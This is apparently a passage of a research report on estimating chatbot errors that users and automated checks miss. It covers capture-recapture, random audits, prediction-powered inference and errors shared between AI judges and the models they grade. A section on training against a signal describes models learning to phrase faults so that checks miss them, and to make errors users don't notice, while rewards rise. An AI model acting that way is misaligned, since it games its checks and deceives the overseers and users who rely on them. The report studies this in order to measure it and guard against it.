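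Other studies survey the same people again later. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) compared a chatbot that helps people set goals with a written questionnaire and a control group. Immediately afterwards, people's average willingness to recommend what they had used was 6.83 for the chatbot, 5.47 for the questionnaire and 4.73 for the control. Two weeks later, the chatbot group's sense of being accountable for their goals had dropped significantly and no longer differed significantly from the questionnaire group's. A company that relied on the first survey would have overestimated how long this advantage lasts. The study also reports that AI assistance improved people's progress, so the drop does not necessarily mean the chatbot failed.

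First impressions can also last. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot designed to change how people think about a breakup. Afterwards, 61.7% of its users reported a sudden insight, compared with 19.3% of a control group who only filled in surveys. Among those who replied a week later, the figures were 55.7% and 22.8%. Users who had come to think the session was a waste of time may have been less likely to reply, so the true decline among chatbot users could be larger.

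Users' opinions of a chatbot can also improve with use. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over several sessions, some with a chatbot that personalised its answers. People found the chatbot slightly more useful over time, whether or not it was personalised. At the first session, those with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than the control group. Those whose chatbot had learned about them from a survey then gradually caught up. A one-day trial would not have shown that much of the survey-based version's disadvantage was temporary.

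None of these four studies had people rate the same answer again after using it. In principle, a company could easily do this by showing users an answer from the previous week, asking whether they had acted on it and how that had turned out, and comparing the reply with their original rating. It would learn how often users were later disappointed by an answer they had accepted. However, respondents might not be representative of all users, and the company would still miss errors that users never discover.

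In the deep-research study, one participant thought the tool could save time "on the order of days". Balepur and colleagues note that people have difficulty predicting such benefits. They recommend longer studies that also record how much time people spend and which citations they open.

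## Estimating the failures that nobody reports

Errors that both users and a company's checks miss go unrecorded, so the company can only estimate their number. It can do this from the errors that users and checks did find, or by having experts review a random sample.

Adding up complaints and flags gives the wrong total for faulty answers. In the invented help-desk example, the 164 complaints and 476 flags add up to 640. That total counts 30 answers twice, includes 220 false alarms and leaves out 810 of the 1,200 faulty answers. Double counting and false alarms raise the total and missed faults lower it, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

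### Estimating from the overlap

Biologists who want to know how many animals live in an area catch some, mark them and release them. Later they catch a second sample and see how many have marks. If most do, the population is probably small. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, explain how the same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate the number of faults in a document. If users find n₁ faults, checks find n₂, and *m* faults are on both lists:

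estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ *m*

In the example, users report 120 faults and the checks flag 300, with 30 in both groups, so the estimate is 120 × 300 ÷ 30, or 1,200. The checks catch a quarter of the faults that users report (30 of 120). If they also catch a quarter of all faults, the total is four times 300.

Reviewers have to remove the false alarms from the lists before applying the formula. With the unverified lists, it gives 164 × 476 ÷ 30, or about 2,600. Reviewers also have to decide whether a complaint and a flag concern the same fault, because a user may object to the price in an answer that the checks flagged for a wrong date.

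The estimate is imprecise even when the method works, because it depends on only 30 shared faults. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 840 to 1,510.

### When the overlap misleads

Capture-recapture assumes that the checks are as likely to catch a fault that users reported as one that they didn't. If the true number of faults were 1,200 but the checks were more likely to catch reported ones, the overlap could be 60 instead of 30, and the estimate would fall to 600. If the checks were less likely to catch reported faults, the overlap could be 10, and the estimate would rise to 3,600.

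An overlap of 60 could easily arise because some faults are easier to notice than others. Suppose 300 of the 1,200 faults are obvious, such as dead links, and 900 are subtle. Users report 105 obvious faults and 15 subtle ones, while the checks flag 165 obvious faults and 135 subtle ones. Even if users and checks find faults of each kind independently, about 58 obvious faults and two subtle ones will be on both lists, and the estimate will be half the true total.

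The company could estimate each kind of fault separately, and some software engineers have grouped faults this way. The average overlaps would give the correct totals, 300 and 900. But the estimate for subtle faults would depend on an overlap of about two answers. If the overlap were one answer, the estimate would be 2,025, and if it were four, the estimate would be 506.

The overlap can also be too small because users and checks look for different things. Users complain about unhelpful answers, while a monitor that reads the model's reasoning can flag an invented search that no user could have noticed. The formula also leaves out faults that neither can detect. If the user believes a wrong date and the AI judge treats it as correct, the error has no chance of appearing on either list.

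Software engineers have used capture-recapture in inspections since 1992 (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*). Several inspectors read the same document separately, and the overlap between their lists of faults gives an estimate of how many faults they all missed. Briand and colleagues tested this with NASA software professionals on requirements documents containing 15 to 29 known faults. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough by their standards, and most estimates were too low. With three inspectors, one of the better versions typically gave estimates 27% too low. Documents with more faults produced fewer extreme estimates, but the typical error changed little, so a chatbot's much larger number of faults would not necessarily reduce that error.

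A company with one list of complaints and one list of flags is in a similar position to a team of two inspectors. *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 2001) is more positive about such teams. In its simulations, a capture-recapture model that allows for inspectors of different ability led to better decisions about whether to repeat an inspection than a policy of never repeating one. That policy is a weak baseline, and although the method worked well when its assumptions held, they are hard to meet with complaints and flags.

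With three or more lists, statisticians can allow for some dependence between pairs of lists, but the estimate can still be badly wrong without any warning. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate how many AI agents' actions were missing from every log. In a live test, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. In a simulation with three logs, Theodoro made losses a fifth more common for actions that one log could never record. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before.

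Faults in chatbot answers are probably dependent in the same way, since a subtle error is more likely than an obvious one to escape every check. Theodoro also cites an attempt to count labelling errors with several AI judges. Its intervals were valid but so wide that they were no more useful than a plain count.

### Random audits

A random audit doesn't require users and checks to be independent, because experts look directly at answers that drew no complaint or flag. In the help-desk example, experts review all 610 answers that drew a complaint or a flag and 400 chosen at random from the other 9,390. In a typical sample, they will find faults in 34 or 35 of the 400, or about 8.6%, with a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points. This suggests about 810 unreported faults, give or take 250. Adding the 390 faults found among the 610 answers gives a total between about 950 and 1,450.

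If the company wanted only the overall fault rate, it would do better to choose all 1,010 answers at random from the full 10,000, because the margin of error would be 1.9 points instead of 2.5. Reviewing every complaint and flag is still useful, because the company learns which answers to correct and how many flags are false alarms.

The company can also use an audit to correct later capture-recapture estimates. When 60 faults are on both lists, capture-recapture predicts 240 unreported faults, but an audit would find about 840, so the company could multiply its predictions by 3.5 until the next audit. It would need a new audit after any change to the model or the checks, because such a change could alter the relationship between complaints and flags.

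Audits depend on the reviewers' skill. If the experts overlook one fault in three, they will find 23 faulty answers in the sample, and the estimate of unreported faults will fall from 810 to 540. This is realistic, since peer reviewers in one trial missed about two-thirds of the major errors planted in a paper. Experts may also read less carefully if they know that nobody objected to an answer, so the company should mix reported and unreported answers and hide which is which. The experts also need permission to read conversations that nobody has reported.

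A sample of 400 is also too small to rule out rare faults. If the experts find no dangerous answers in it, as many as 0.75% of the unreported answers, or about 70, could still be dangerous.

Planting known faults and counting how many the checks catch is cheaper than an audit. Briand and colleagues trace this idea in software testing to 1972, but also cite the objection that planted faults are much easier to find than natural ones. The AI judge in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study likewise agreed with human annotators far more on planted errors than on problems that real users raised. A company that relied on planted faults would therefore tend to underestimate how many real faults its checks miss.

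### Correcting an AI judge with a small expert sample

Experts can review only a few hundred answers, but an AI judge can grade all of them. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe the basic version, which amounts to:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the other answers + (experts' rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

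Suppose the help desk's checks act as the judge, and experts review 400 answers chosen at random from all 10,000. The experts find 48 faulty answers (12%), while the checks flagged 19 of the 400 (4.75%), so the checks' rate on this sample is 7.25 percentage points too low. Adding those 7.25 points to the checks' rate on the other 9,600 answers, about 4.76%, gives an estimated failure rate of 12.0%. This estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, as long as the sample is random and the experts are right.

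The 48 faulty answers would have given 12% without the judge. What the judge can add is a smaller margin of error, and this depends on how closely its verdicts follow the experts'. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show that the share of expert reviews saved is roughly ρ², the square of the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. This applies when the judge grades far more answers than the experts do. If *b* is the share of answers that are faulty, *r* the share of faults that the judge catches and *f* the share of all answers that it flags:

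ρ² = *b*(*r* − *f*)² ÷ ((1 − *b*) × *f*(1 − *f*))

The table shows the result when 12% of answers are faulty.

| Faults the judge catches | Good answers it flags | Expert reviews needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | about 880 |
| 25% | 0% | about 770 |
| 50% | 2% | about 660 |
| 90% | 2% | about 260 |

The first row describes the help desk's checks, which would save only 12% of the experts' work. Eliminating every false alarm would raise the saving to 23%. A judge that misses most faults passes most faulty answers, so its verdicts contain little information about which answers are faulty. These savings require a tuned version of the method that gives a weak judge less weight. With the basic formula, the help desk would save about 3%.

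Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the older correction, which uses a judge's recall and false-alarm rate. The older correction is especially unreliable when recall is low, because it divides by the difference between recall and the false-alarm rate. For the help desk, that difference is only 0.23, so any error in the flag rate becomes more than four times as large.

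The method in the last row of the table requires a judge that is considerably more accurate than the chatbot, and there may be no such judge for the newest models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, methods of this kind can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. They found even smaller savings in their experiments.

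A company can sometimes get a more precise estimate by using the AI judge only where it is reliable. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) combined AI judgements with people's choices between pairs of answers. The tuned method improved the estimate only marginally, because the AI's judgements were only weakly correlated with people's choices. A version that first identified the comparisons on which the AI was likely to agree with people did significantly better. This can reduce the margin of error, but experts still have to judge the cases that the AI gets wrong.

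### The cost of expert judgement

At 15 minutes per answer, an audit of 400 answers takes 100 hours. A company could afford that for a help desk, but auditing answers on specialist subjects costs much more. Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, give clinical text as an example of a field where expert labels are expensive. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to assess AI systems on executives' decisions, notes that another group of experts would give different scores, which makes it harder to add new models fairly once the original group is no longer available.

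A company can afford to estimate its fault rate, but not to have experts find every faulty answer. In the help-desk audit, experts would identify about 35 of the 810 unreported faults, and users would be left with the other 775.

Sometimes the truth becomes known too late for an audit to use it. Bajaj discusses an example that was not a language model, the UK Post Office's accounting system Horizon. From 1999, Horizon produced accounting discrepancies that led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. The errors went undetected for years because the audits treated the system's output as correct.

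### Errors that judges share with the models they grade

AI judges are cheap, but they often make the same mistakes as the model they are grading. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

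If a chatbot and its judge both get the same 100 questions wrong, about 60 of their wrong answers will match, and a judge that passes any answer matching its own will pass those 60. Kim and colleagues found that judges used in this way overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Choosing a judge from another company helps only partly, because more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies.

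Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key. The judges also had no outside sources. A judge that can search the web or read the records of an agent's work doesn't have to rely on its own beliefs, so it should share fewer errors with the model.

Adding more LLM judges helps less than one might expect. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) asked 32 models questions such as whether one statement followed from another. By one measure, the 32 models together were worth only about two independent votes. People often disagree on such questions, so the figure may be different for plain factual errors.

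Shared errors also undermine capture-recapture. If a company used two similar AI judges to produce its two lists, the judges would tend to catch and miss the same faults, so the overlap would be too large and the estimated total too low.

### Training on a signal

A signal may also stop being informative once a company trains its model on it. Suppose the help desk trains its chatbot to avoid flags, and the number of correct flags falls from 300 to 150. The chatbot may now make 1,050 faults instead of 1,200, or it may still make 1,200 but phrase more of them in ways that the checks don't recognise. The flags would look the same in both cases, and experts would have to review about 7,000 randomly chosen answers from each version of the chatbot to tell the cases apart reliably.

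Bajaj describes this as a form of evaluation blindness that begins in training. The model's reward rises as expected, but its answers get worse by the standard the reward was meant to represent. In experiments Bajaj cites, this happened once training had moved the model far enough from its starting point. Because the usual training measurements look normal, the company may discover the decline only when people review the answers.

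Training on users' approval carries the same risk. Meta's chatbot received more heart reactions as its helpfulness score fell. A model trained to avoid complaints could learn to make errors that users don't notice. The risk is smaller when a check catches nearly every case of a fault. If a rule recognises every phone number, for example, a model can avoid the flag only by leaving phone numbers out. A check that catches a quarter of faults leaves the model many ways to avoid a flag without improving the answer.

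### Varied checks and held-out audits

Companies can limit these problems by using checks that fail in different ways. Li and colleagues formed panels of five or seven AI judges, starting with the most accurate. They then replaced at most two members of each panel, swapping judges that were among the most accurate but duplicated one another for less accurate judges that made different mistakes. This made the panels' errors more varied, which was equivalent to adding 25% to 56% more independent human opinions, and slightly improved the panels' accuracy.

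Checks that don't rely on a model's beliefs should add more variety. A program can run the code in an answer, compare a refund policy with the official text, or look up whether an agent really opened a file. These checks cover only faults that someone has thought to test for, so they can't replace an audit.

In a held-out audit, the company never trains the model on the results, so the model cannot learn from them what satisfies the reviewers. The protection is incomplete, because a company that keeps producing new versions until one passes is still selecting for the reviewers' approval. This pressure is weaker than training on thousands of their verdicts, and the company can reduce it further by using fresh answers and changing the reviewers.

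The most useful data for measuring these blind spots would include a user's judgement, a check's result and an expert's judgement for each answer. Potts and Sudhof have users' reactions and AI labels for 100,000 conversations, but no expert labels for the full set. Don-Yehiya and colleagues come closer, with users' objections, an AI judge's rulings and human annotations of a sample. But their real conversations all contain an objection, so they can't be used to estimate how many faults users let pass.

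A company that ran random audits would collect verdicts from users, internal checks and auditors. Without revealing any conversations, it could publish how many faults were found by users alone, by checks alone, by both and by neither. Outsiders could then calculate how strongly complaints and flags depend on each other, and whether an estimate based on their overlap is likely to be too high or too low.
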